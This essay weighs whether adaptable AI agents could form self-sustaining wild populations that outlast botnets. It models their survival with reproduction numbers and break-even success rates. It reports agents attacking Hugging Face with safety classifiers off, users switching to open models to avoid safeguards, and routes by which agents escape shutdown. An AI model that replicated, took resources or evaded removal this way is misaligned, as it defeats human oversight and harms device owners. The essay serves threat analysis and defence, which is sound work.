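# Whether adaptability helps or hurts the survival of AI agent populations in the wild

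## Botnets, AI agents and what survival means for a population

Botnets are networks of hijacked computers and household devices, usually run by a human operator. Some have lasted for years using small programs with fixed behaviour. AI agents could in principle form similar populations, with copies on many machines and no person in effective control. Researchers disagree about whether such a population would outlast a botnet. Some think it would, because agents can adapt and look for the resources they need. Others think it would die out sooner, because agents are expensive to run, make mistakes and attract notice.

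### Small programs and large models

Mirai was a typical botnet. In 2016, a group of criminals took over home routers and internet-connected cameras and used them to flood chosen targets with traffic. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* recounts that one attack also hit Dyn, a company that helps turn website names into network addresses, and many users in the United States and parts of Europe lost access to Amazon, PayPal and Reddit. Each hijacked device in such a network is a host, the general word for a machine that runs a copy of a program or agent.

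A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person starting each copy. An operator can use a worm to build a botnet, which is a group of infected machines under the operator's command. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) give WannaCry as an example of a traditional worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. WannaCry relied on weaknesses that its makers had chosen in advance, so a patch (a software update that closes a weakness) can stop a worm like it from spreading.

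An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. The software sends the model a text containing the goal, the available tools and what has happened so far. The model responds with more text, which may include a command. The software runs the command, adds the result to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model. Nobody has to write the sequence of actions in advance, which is the main difference between an agent and the program inside a botnet.

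The model is a file of numbers, called weights, and running it to produce output is called inference. A botnet program may take up about a hundred kilobytes. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested a small model with nine billion weights on unfamiliar hardware for the AI developer Anthropic. Those weights fill about 18 gigabytes at the common precision of two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to 4.5 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the size of GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters (another word for weights), as more than a terabyte. Over a connection of ten megabits per second, the hundred-kilobyte program transfers in under a tenth of a second, the 18-gigabyte file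 in four hours and a terabyte in a little over nine days.

After receiving the file, a machine still has to run the model. It must keep the weights in memory it can read quickly, normally working memory, and do a large amount of arithmetic for every fragment of text. A cheap television box cannot hold an 18-gigabyte model. Several boxes can hold it together if each stores a slice, a technique called sharding, but then one copy of the agent occupies several hosts and may stop when any of them drops out.

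A wild agent population is a set of running agents, and their copies, that no person effectively supervises. Nobody has reported one that sustains itself. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) writes that agents have already broken into systems and out of their containment, but he still calls full escape hypothetical. Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* quotes Zhou and Freeman as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

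### What a replicator copies, and what it needs

Designs for a replicating agent differ in where the model runs, which largely determines what could stop the agent.

A weight-based replicator copies its own model to new machines and runs it there. It can carry the weights along or, as Zhou and Freeman note, download them again from a public collection. It has no supplier who could cancel its account, but it continuously needs hosts with enough storage, memory and processing power. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), self-replicating AI malware would have to live as a parasite on its host machines because language models need so much computing power. The newsletter also describes a prototype from the security company Dreadnode that co-opts an AI system already on the device. Such an agent has no weights to move, but it can run only where an owner has installed a suitable model.

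An API-based replicator copies only its instructions and memory, which are a handful of text files, often no larger than a botnet program. Almost any computer can run the software around them. The model itself is hosted by someone else, and the agent sends it requests through an API (application programming interface), a channel between programs. This lets the agent use a far better model than the computer it runs on could hold. But it depends on the provider continuing to answer its requests, on an account in good standing and, usually, on money.

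How much money is a matter that Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, put into an inequality. An agent funds itself over a given period, such as a day or a week, if

expected revenue ≥ inference + external tools + rented computing and storage + transaction fees + retries.

Retries are the calls and computing time wasted when an attempt fails. An agent that succeeds at half its attempts, and repeats each task until it works, pays for two attempts per success on average. Because the condition concerns averages, an agent that meets it can still run out of money after a bad week unless it keeps a reserve. A weight-based replicator on hijacked machines shifts most of these costs to the machines' owners, whose electricity bills rise and whose devices slow down.

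In a hybrid, fixed code does the routine work and calls a model only when something unexpected happens. Most hosts then carry only a small program, and the model can run on a few stronger machines or with a commercial provider. If the link to the model fails, the fixed code keeps running as an ordinary worm or botnet program but can no longer adapt to surprises. Michael Bailey, a security researcher at Georgia Tech who co-wrote a study of Mirai, told Engadget that a real AI botnet might work similarly, with a small coordination tool on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

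Bailey also objects to calling some designs "self-replicating", and the objection has merit. Tom's Hardware explains that in one of Zhou and Freeman's set-ups, the machines on the test network could not hold GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each machine. GLM-5.2 therefore planned the spread without being copied itself. A weight-based replicator in the strict sense must be small enough for its hosts and able to organise its own next copy.

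### Four meanings of "adaptability"

In general, adaptability is a program's ability to work out a new course of action when conditions differ from those it was built for. Writers on replicating agents use the word for several abilities that need not occur together. In an early report, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, then on the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, coined "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's combined ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to novel challenges. Qu and colleagues likewise list resource autonomy and adaptive capability as separate properties of the agents they define.

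In its narrowest sense, adaptability means solving problems during a run. An agent meets a device it has no instructions for, reads the error messages, tries something else and perhaps gets in. Zhou and Freeman use this sense when they write that a replicating model, unlike other malware, could figure out unfamiliar devices on its own. So do Guan and colleagues, whose worm generates a separate strategy for each machine. When a copy of the agent stops, it loses whatever it worked out this way unless it has stored the result somewhere.

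An agent can also pass what it has learned to its copies as prompts, code and notes. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* compares this to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what a parent acquired during its life. Ordinary selection can operate at the same time, because copies whose files happen to suit their surroundings last longer and leave more descendants, whether or not any of them has learned anything. Neither process changes the model's weights. Bailey says in Engadget that an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models before it could change its behaviour in the way some worms do. Copies inherit mistaken notes as readily as sound ones, so Qu and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent tests each change before adopting it and reverses it if performance falls.

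Resource-seeking means acting to obtain computing power, money or access in order to keep running. It doesn't require much problem-solving. For example, a fixed program that mines cryptocurrency on a hijacked computer brings in money by repeating the same routine, although the money goes to its operator. It is at least as easy to imagine an agent that solves hard technical problems but never looks for a way to pay its bills.

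Finally, a human operator can update the program. Botnets have always had this kind of adaptability. Mirai ran on routers and cameras with different kinds of processor, but Bailey points out that each new kind required human work, at minimum recompiling the code. In his account, automating that work would be new.

If manufacturers patch the vulnerability that a population uses to spread, what happens next depends on whether and how the population can adapt. A fixed worm with no operator can no longer enter patched machines. A botnet's operator can write and send out a new version, but this may take days or weeks and requires that the operator is still free and interested. An agent that solves problems during its run may look for another route at once, though it may not find one. If it does, a copy that inherits its notes can start from there instead of repeating the search. Resource-seeking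 does not get around the patch, but it may keep the agent running while it searches.

Human operators complicate any comparison between botnets and wild agent populations. A botnet that has lasted for years has usually had people who repaired, moved and rewrote it, so the fixed program alone does not explain its survival. A wild agent population would by definition lack such people, so to outlast a well-run botnet, its agents would have to be better at maintenance than human criminals. An agent population might well fail to do that and still outlast a fixed program that nobody maintains.

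### When a population survives

How long a population lasts can be almost unrelated to how long each copy lasts. If the removal rate (the share of running copies lost per day to cleaning, shutdown, reboot or failure) is 20 percent, a copy lasts five days on average and has about a one in 800 chance of reaching thirty days. A population of 1,000 such copies still stays at 1,000 as long as it starts 200 working replacements a day, though only about one of the original copies is left after a month. By contrast, a population of 1,000 copies that loses 1 percent a day and never replicates shrinks to about 25 after a year, even though each copy lasts a hundred days on average.

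Qu and colleagues build the same distinction into their scale of independence. An agent that earns enough to pay for itself but runs on one host ends when somebody shuts that host down, however much money it has. An agent that can set itself up elsewhere can survive the loss of any one host, so survival becomes a property of the lineage, the line of descent from one original. By their criterion, the lineage persists when new viable copies come online faster than existing copies are taken down. (The reproduction number, the average number of new hosts that one host's copy takes over before removal, expresses the same condition copy by copy.) A copy that starts but then fails to work, or fails to replicate in its turn, is not viable and does not make up for a loss.

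Averages of this kind leave out two ways a population can die out. A small population can die out by chance. With three copies and a daily removal rate of 20 percent, the chance of losing all three on the same day is a little under 1 percent, assuming they fail independently. This is very unlikely in a large population, but its copies may fail together if they share a dependency. If every copy uses the same model provider, a single decision by that provider can stop them all. If the chance of such an event is 5 percent each month, the population has about a 54 percent chance of lasting the year, however fast it replicates.

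Losing every host is less final for a botnet than for a wild population of AI agents. A botnet's operator can start it again if they still have the code. A wild population has no operator, so it stays extinct unless somebody restarts it, by accident or on purpose.

A population can survive without growing. If it only replaces its losses, it can persist at a few hundred hosts for years, while one that doubles every day may exhaust the machines within its reach and collapse. How long a population survives also doesn't determine how much harm it does, so a finding that wild agents die out quickly would not show that they are harmless. Mirai is remembered for attacks that were over quickly, and a worm that defenders stop within a week can already have done most of its damage. A persistent population of agents might do little beyond consuming other people's electricity and bandwidth.

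One view is that adaptability helps a population survive longer, because agents that can get around a patch, an unfamiliar device or a lost source of funds will keep replacing the copies they lose. The opposing view is that the components that make agents adaptable shorten the population's survival, because they make each copy expensive to run, prone to error and easy to notice. Such copies will disappear faster than they can replicate, in conditions where a small fixed program would have lasted.

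## What sceptics and their opponents argue

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay warning that AI agents might soon be able to build a lasting botnet across the whole internet and calling for the AI industry to slow down (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). He was responding partly to an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

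Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes Amodei on the agents in July, which had worked together against targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that a more capable group that strayed as far from its developers' intentions could have caused catastrophic damage. Because AI is improving quickly, he worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet "with a persistent botnet", at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

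Amodei did not explain how the botnet would persist. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) notes that Amodei gave few specifics, and that the agents in the July incident were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity) switched off. Their developer was also paying to run them, so the incident is weak evidence that agents could find and keep computers of their own.

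Anthropic addressed this gap in October with Zhou and Freeman's post. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes the post as apparently the first attempt to explain how such a botnet could arise. Much of the post concerns models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, whereas many of Amodei's critics had the largest models in mind. Some of their objections are much weaker against small models.

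### Why sceptics expect agents to die out

In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls the idea of models replicating on other systems "completely unrealistic", because the best current models need massive data centres and very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence reaches the same conclusion about Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

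Neither argument rules out a population that runs on weaker models. A well-equipped desktop computer can hold a compressed 30-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 15 gigabytes.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, focuses more on running costs. He told Sabin that traditional botnets hijack devices at little ongoing cost, while a swarm of agents needs models and computing power. If the agents use a commercial model, its provider can monitor them and cut them off. If they use an openly available model, the attackers have to pay for the computing. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Agents that steal computing power avoid this expense, although machines strong enough to run a model are harder to find than badly secured routers.

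Large files also attract attention. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who suggests that an attacker would be easy to notice when sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host. He expects defenders to catch such a model before it spreads out of control. In an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, the agent copied a file of about 119 gigabytes to each new machine. At ten megabits per second, each copy would take more than 26 hours.

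O'Reilly's objection is persuasive for a company that monitors its network, but most households have nobody watching their traffic. Noticing a copy also doesn't shorten its life unless somebody removes it. An API-based replicator avoids the large transfer, but it sends all its requests to a provider, who may notice a pattern that a household would miss.

Agents also work from a record that includes their own earlier output, so a mistake early in a long task, such as a false assumption, can spoil the later steps. Qu and colleagues describe this problem, although they consider self-funding agents a near-term possibility. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects, on which even leading agents had success rates as low as 2.5 percent. That result dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

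Another risk of adaptation is that an agent can lose abilities when it rewrites its instructions or memory. Qu and colleagues regard reliable self-modification as an open problem. A fixed program can't fail in this way because it never rewrites itself, although its operator can send it a bad update.

The objections about size and error reinforce each other, because the models that handle long tasks best tend to be too large for ordinary hosts, and the models that fit on those hosts fail more often. Anthropic's results follow this pattern. The Korea Times reports that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual tasks but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. GLM-5.2, which is about 25 times larger, and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security measures removed.

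The gap may not last. Anthropic projects that smaller models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Chris Canal, who runs the AI testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget he would have named summer 2027 as the time to be really worried. On this point, Canal and Anthropic differ mainly about timing, and by less than a year.

Other sceptics doubt that agents could get into enough devices. Michael Bailey, the Mirai researcher, says that even misbehaving agents would struggle against hardened devices. He recommends the usual defences against worms, such as installing patches, isolating devices and using good passwords. These work only where people use them, and according to Gulf News, schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch their software and build defences.

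Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, points out that the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. She considers taking over all of it nearly impossible and very expensive. This is a good objection to Amodei's phrase about "the entire internet", but a weaker one to the claim that agents could persist, since a population can survive on a tiny fraction of the world's devices.

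Another question is why an agent would try to survive. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents in the July incident did what their training had rewarded, in a test environment with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue. In the Palisade experiment, the researchers told the models to replicate.

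These observations weaken the idea that agents will start to spread on their own initiative, but they don't show that a population would fail once it had started. Qu and colleagues argue that a person could launch a self-sustaining agent for profit, out of ideology or as an experiment and then walk away, so the agent would need no motive beyond its original instructions.

A few sceptics mainly object that the evidence is too weak. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, told Sabin that the idea of a malicious swarm was "far-fetched" and that nobody had shown how to get from concept to reality. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, responded to Anthropic's October post in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). He found the paper interesting but said that running a small model on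 cheap televisions was not a security crisis, and he saw "vendor exaggeration".

Neither man gives a reason why agents would die out. They argue that the evidence so far doesn't justify the alarm, which can be true even if what will happen is very uncertain. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that nobody yet knows how likely autonomous spread is, but that it is neither impossible nor certain.

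### Why others expect agents to persist

People who expect agents to survive point first to their ability to improvise. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Global News that he worried about a worm that could work out how to hijack devices as it went along. Guan and colleagues see the same advantage, as do Zhou and Freeman.

Suppose 2 percent of reachable devices share one weakness, and another 8 percent each have some other weakness. Once the shared weakness is patched, a worm that can exploit only that weakness has no devices left to enter, while an agent can still try up to 8 percent of devices. How many it can enter depends on its skill. Bailey could accept this, because his point concerns the other 90 percent. The disagreement is about how much of the internet remains badly secured in ways that an agent could discover for itself.

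Li also warned that there might be no single place to shut down an AI system spread across many devices, and Anthropic makes the same point. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, told Gulf News that an agent could move to outside hardware and either pay for the service or run without the knowledge of whoever was paying. Its developer could then no longer switch it off. Thickstun accepts that if models could replicate on other systems, people would shut down copies in one place while new ones appeared in countries beyond their reach.

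The argument holds for weight-based replicators but not for API-based ones, which stop if their provider refuses to serve them. A fixed worm that spreads without an operator also has no central switch, so this feature alone gives agents no advantage over it. Defenders can still act without a central switch. Engadget reports that Anthropic suggests internet providers notify customers with infected devices, then restrict those customers to a short list of safe websites. Internet providers used this approach against Mirai with great effect.

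A population that spreads slowly can still survive if people are slow to clean up the devices it runs on. Anthropic accepts that an AI worm on weak hardware could take days to complete parts of the replication process, but says the network could still grow if each compromised device infected enough others. Suppose that an attempt to take over a new host lasts four days and that half of all attempts succeed. If people remove 20 percent of copies a day, each copy takes over an average of about 0.35 new hosts before its removal, and the population shrinks. If they remove 1 percent a day, the average is about 12, and the population grows.

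Qu and colleagues, whose paper centres on resource-seeking, rank agents by independence. Agents at the top of their scale cover their own costs, replicate, and revise their strategies, tools and code when platforms change their rules or a source of profit disappears. Qu and colleagues expect agents that can adapt in this way to keep their income in unstable conditions where less adaptable agents would lose it.

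Their evidence that agents can earn a living is weak. They cite an agent that reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model whose developer says it costs roughly one dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous use. Together, these figures would leave $32 for hosting, tools, fees and failed attempts. But they come from different systems, and the $200 figure comes from one person's LinkedIn post. Most existing agents that hold their own funds rely on a single source of income, usually issuing novelty cryptocurrencies, so a change in one platform's policy can leave them with no income.

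Sceptics object that self-funding is too difficult. Qu and colleagues agree that it is difficult for now, but argue that an agent only has to make a profit in a few kinds of work, or some of the time. Sceptics also object that providers and governments will block such agents. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent can spread across several providers and countries, so central control affects how common these agents are, but not whether they exist. However, controls that keep a population down to a handful of copies also threaten its survival, because bad luck can then wipe it out.

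Seeking resources may also put agents at risk. Qu and colleagues expect that an agent trying to maximise revenue could drift into spam, fraud or other illegal work because it pays better. Victims and the police would then have a reason to look for the agent. A copy that uses few resources and steals nothing might earn less but survive longer.

A separate argument concerns replicators that run on a hosted model through an API. Some writers call them personality self-replicators, because they copy the files that define an agent's character, aims and memories, but not the model. Such an agent can solve problems about as well as the hosted model allows, yet it copies itself as easily as a simple virus. It can also try to improve each copy, so deliberate redesign could work alongside natural selection.

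Faster copying also lets a population tolerate more failures. If only one copy in a hundred works, sending a hundred copies at ten megabits per second takes about 110 days for a 119-gigabyte file and eight seconds for a 100-kilobyte set of text files. Each attempt still uses paid requests to the model, so comparing transfer times alone overstates the advantage of small files. The argument also assumes that useful changes turn up often enough to make up for harmful ones. Many biological lineages have gone extinct despite variation and selection, and a lineage of agents could too.

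The provider is the main obstacle for these agents. Sabin reports that, according to Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, malicious users have in several cases switched to openly available models after running into Claude's safeguards. Safeguards on open models are easier to get around, and Canal told Engadget that nobody has yet found a robust way to stop an open model from acting as a worm. An agent that switches to an open model escapes the provider's monitoring, but it may have to use a weaker model and find a machine to run it on.

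Some people argue that agents can be a threat without being reliable. Jack Nelson, the chief information security officer of the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of agents making good enough decisions at machine speed could cause real disruption. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that persistent swarms could already do billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Both men are talking about harm, and agents that are good enough to cause a day of disruption may still be too unreliable to replace the copies they lose over a year.

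### Agents in place of botnet operators

Bailey's position is between the two camps. He expects self-replicating models to appear, but he told Engadget that AI would "redistribute" the labour of building botnets rather than make new kinds of attack possible. He expects models to take over work that people now do, such as adapting a program to new devices, and so change the economics between attackers and defenders.

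Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, described an actual case in similar terms. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its Claude model to automate attacks. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Mitchell argued that the attackers used existing tools and replaced the person who would normally operate them with an agent. He said defenders faced nothing new but had less time to spot the attack and respond.

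Watkins likewise told Live Science that criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks were a more realistic near-term concern than a powerful model roaming the internet. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, called the agent in the Palisade experiment "more a worm with a planner attached".

If they are right, the longest-lived botnets of the next few years will probably have both an AI model and a human operator. The model can make routine repairs quickly, and the operator can pay the bills, correct the model's mistakes and restart the network after a takedown. A wild agent population would have to find hosts among the same badly secured devices without an operator's help. AI could then make botnets more durable while leaving wild populations at a disadvantage.

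This view holds only if people keep doing some essential part of the work. According to TechRadar, AI carried out roughly 80 to 90 percent of the work in the attacks that Mitchell discussed, but still needed vital human input. That greatly reduces the labour a criminal group needs. A wild population has nobody to do the remaining 10 to 20 percent, and may collapse if that part includes noticing that a plan has failed or finding a new source of money. If models learn to do those jobs too, botnets will no longer need their operators, and Bailey's view will differ little from Anthropic's.

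### The factual disagreements

One disagreement is about how many machines within an agent's reach could run a sufficiently capable model. Thickstun thinks very few could, while Anthropic believes cheap devices could pool their memory and processing power. To settle this, researchers would need to know what hardware is exposed on the internet and how small a model can be and still manage the whole replication process. Smaller models keep improving, so any answer will need regular updating.

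Another question is whether agents can complete that process repeatedly. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides autonomous replication into four main abilities, including obtaining the model's weights, deploying copies on new systems, and acquiring money or computing power. Such tests can show which ability an agent lacks, but they are weaker evidence of whether it can use all four in sequence. An agent that succeeds at each 80 percent of the time would succeed at all four only about 41 percent of the time, if the failures are independent.

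End-to-end trials are more informative. Casanova-Mazet notes that in Palisade's experiment, the success rate rose within twelve months from 6 to 81 percent for Anthropic's best models and from 0 to 33 percent for OpenAI's. However, the machines in that experiment were vulnerable by design. Better evidence about survival would come from trials that run for many generations on networks where most machines are secure and defenders respond.

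The two sides also make different assumptions about how easily agents can be removed. O'Reilly expects defenders to catch agents early because they are noisy, while Anthropic expects them to be hard to shut down. Records of past botnets show how long devices stay infected with small, quiet programs. Agents would probably be easier to notice than these programs, so researchers would also have to measure how much traffic and processing agents add to a typical device, and whether owners or internet providers respond.

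To support itself, an agent that pays for its computing power must earn at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues complain that no comprehensive test measures an agent's revenue and costs together. A useful trial would run for months, include the cost of every failed attempt and give the agent no extra money when it ran short. A trial of agents that steal computing power would instead measure how long they keep each machine and how much work they get out of it.

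To test directly whether adaptability helps, researchers could also release two versions of the same program on identical isolated networks, one with access to a model and one limited to fixed instructions. They would apply the same patches and removals to both and count the working copies over time. If the adaptive version lasted longer only when its computing was free, that would support Lee's argument about cost. If it lasted longer even after paying for its own computing, the sceptics would have to rely on their arguments about hardened devices and quick removal.

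## A model of when adaptability pays

To predict the outcome of such a trial, researchers would need to know how often each copy tries to take over another machine, how many of its targets are vulnerable, how often it succeeds on those, and how quickly people remove it. Epidemiologists combine similar quantities to predict whether a disease will spread. Xu, Lu and Xu (2012), in *Push- and Pull-based Epidemic Spreading in Networks*, credit Kephart and White with bringing this method to computer viruses in 1991. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, later derived a mathematical model from data on Code Red, a worm that spread in July 2001.

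### The reproduction number

Let *a* be the number of attempts that one copy makes per day, *f* the fraction of its targets that it could take at all, *s* its success rate on those, and *m* the removal rate. A copy then takes over *a × f × s* new hosts per day. It lasts 1/*m* days on average, so before its removal it takes over

R = a × f × s / m

new hosts. This is the reproduction number. If R is above 1, the population grows on average. If R is below 1, it shrinks and dies out. At exactly 1 the numbers drift up and down by chance, and Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, show that extinction is certain in that case too, although a large population may take a long time to get there.

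In *Efficient quarantining of scanning worms*, Ganesh, Gunawardena and colleagues (2006) derive the same condition for worms that try network addresses at random. They multiply the fraction of addresses that belong to vulnerable machines by the rate of attempts and by the average time before defenders quarantine an infected machine. Their formula has no separate success rate because the worm they model takes over every vulnerable machine it finds, so *s* is 1.

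Sellke and colleagues point out that whether a worm dies out depends on how many attempts each copy makes in its whole life, which is *a*/*m* here, more than on how fast it makes them. Code Red had about 360,000 vulnerable machines to find among 4.3 billion possible addresses. By their calculation, it would have died out if each copy had made fewer than about 11,930 attempts, whether that took an hour or a month. They proposed capping the number of different addresses that any machine may contact over several weeks. With a cap of 10,000, R for Code Red would have been about 0.84, and they estimated a 99 percent chance that the outbreak would have stayed below 360 machines.

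*Thresholds for virus spread on networks* also counts a copy as removed when somebody disconnects its machine or when it stops trying to spread by itself. Installing a patch on a clean machine lowers *f*, and installing it on an infected machine raises *m* if that also removes the copy.

A copy counts as a success only if it is viable, and *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) applies the same rule to new agents. All the abilities that the AI Security Institute tests in RepliBench therefore contribute to *s*, except persisting on a machine for long periods, which affects *m*.

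### A worked example

This example compares a fixed worm with an AI agent, using invented numbers. The worm makes 1,000 attempts a day. One in 2,000 of the addresses it tries belongs to a machine with the weakness it exploits, and every attempt on such a machine succeeds. People remove 20 percent of its copies each day.

The agent makes one attempt every two days, because it has to study each target and then set up a large model there. Of the devices it tries, 60 percent are vulnerable to it, and it succeeds on 37 percent of those. People remove 5 percent of its copies a day, a rate that favours the agent, since many sceptics expect agents to be easy to notice.

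| Program and conditions | a | f | s | m | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed worm | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Fixed worm, after a patch removes 90% of its targets | 1,000 | 0.00005 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Agent | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| Agent, after the same patch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 1.85 |
| Agent whose traffic gets it noticed | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Agent after the patch, and noticed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.2 | 0.46 |

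The two values of *f* measure different things, because the worm tries addresses blindly and mostly fails, while the agent picks devices that look promising. Real worms have also been much faster than this one. Slammer infected 75,000 machines in less than 15 minutes, according to Ganesh and colleagues.

Before the patch, the worm does slightly better than the agent. The share of targets the agent can take over is 1,200 times the worm's, and its copies last four times as long, but it makes only one attempt for every 2,000 the worm makes and fails at most of them. Adaptability becomes an advantage after the patch, when the worm loses nine tenths of its targets and soon dies out, while the agent loses a sixth of its own and keeps growing.

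If the agent's traffic makes it as easy to remove as the worm, the agent dies out even without a patch. After the patch, its R of 0.46 is still higher than the worm's 0.25, but its numbers would only decline more slowly, halving about every six days instead of every five.

The fixed worm and the agent start with similar values of R, but the worm population grows much faster. A population grows each day by *a × f × s − m*, so the worm's numbers double in a little over two days and the agent's in about eleven. *Persistence-infectivity trade-offs in environmentally transmitted pathogens change population-level disease dynamics* (2018) makes a similar comparison for diseases, using combinations of persistence and infectivity that give the same reproduction number. The worm relies on infectivity, while the agent relies on persistence and is therefore more sensitive to extra cleaning. If defenders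 removed a further 10 percent of copies a day from both populations, the worm's R would fall to about 1.7 and the agent's to about 0.74.

An R above 1 doesn't guarantee survival either, particularly at the start. If successes and removals happen at random moments, a population that begins with one copy of this agent has about a 45 percent chance (1/R) of dying out. If it begins with ten copies, the chance is about 1 in 2,900. R is an average, and copies differ widely in how many new copies they produce. In the outbreaks that *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010) analyses, half of the infected machines never infected another, and a small number infected many.

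### How reliable is reliable enough?

Setting R to 1 and solving for *s* gives the break-even success rate:

s = m / (a × f)

For the agent in the example, this is 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.6), or about 17 percent, well below its actual rate of 37 percent. After the patch, it needs 20 percent. If its traffic instead raises the removal rate to 20 percent a day, it needs 67 percent, and with both changes it needs 80 percent.

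A lab test of the agent's skill alone would give the same 37 percent in all these cases, although the population grows in two of them and dies out in the others. Whether an agent is reliable enough for its population to grow depends on the defenders as well as on the agent. Replication experiments measure the success rate, which is one of the four numbers in the formula. The other three still have to be measured on real networks.

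Crawley and Tanaka derive an equivalent result differently. In their model, the break-even rate is the share of agents lost during one attempt, divided by the number of agents each success adds. The agent in the example loses about 10 percent of its copies during a two-day attempt and gains one copy per success, so 10 percent of all its attempts must succeed for it to break even. Since it can take only 60 percent of its targets, it must succeed on about 17 percent of those, as before. If each success added two copies, about 8 percent would be enough.

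Sometimes even a 100 percent success rate is too low to break even. After the patch, the fixed worm would have to succeed on 400 percent of its vulnerable targets. Better code can't let the worm break even unless it also reaches more machines, makes more attempts or lasts longer.

The model so far covers agents that work alone. Crawley and Tanaka are mainly interested in agents that cooperate, whose joint success rate may rise with their number. They assume that each doubling of the group cuts the failure rate by the same proportion. In their example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 percent of the time but needs 20 percent to break even, and each doubling cuts the failure rate by about 2.4 percent. This population declines if it has fewer than about 463 agents and grows if it has more.

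Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone. Crawley and Tanaka worry that a large population could grow rapidly even though tests on a small one looked safe. But the threshold would also help defenders. If they cut the population in the illustration from 1,000 agents to 400, the rest would decline without further effort. A fixed worm whose copies work separately has no such threshold for defenders to use.

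The evidence for this effect in agents is thin. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to published results for one, four and sixteen agents on tests of computer security and web research, and they treat the fit only as a consistency check. The agents did not have to add members to their own population in either test. The result also depends on how well large groups coordinate. If a shared communication channel becomes a bottleneck, the population may not grow at any size. In a variant of Crawley and Tanaka's illustration where crowding makes large groups less effective, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

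### Wasteful and fatal errors

An agent that misreads a device, tries the wrong approach and gives up wastes an attempt, which lowers *s*. If it crashes its own host, deletes its own files or sets off an alarm, that copy may also be lost, which raises *m*. The difference between these two kinds of error can decide whether a population survives.

Suppose that one in ten of the agent's attempts now goes wrong in some new way. If the error only wastes the attempt, R falls from 2.2 to 2.0. If it also ends the copy, the agent loses an extra 5 percent of its copies a day, because each copy makes one attempt every two days. This doubles the removal rate to 10 percent a day, and R falls to just under 1.

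The fixed worm fails in 1,999 of every 2,000 attempts, but its R is still 2.5 because each attempt uses almost no resources and a failure usually leaves the copy running. An agent's attempts are slower and use more resources, so it has to succeed much more often, but it can still fail most of the time if its failures are harmless.

Working faster does not make up for fatal errors, because the errors also come faster. If a fraction *e* of attempts ends the copy, the removal rate is the background rate plus *a × e*. However many attempts the agent makes, R cannot rise above *f × s / e*, the number of new hosts it gains per fatal error. An agent that destroys or exposes itself more often than it gains a new host will therefore die out at any speed.

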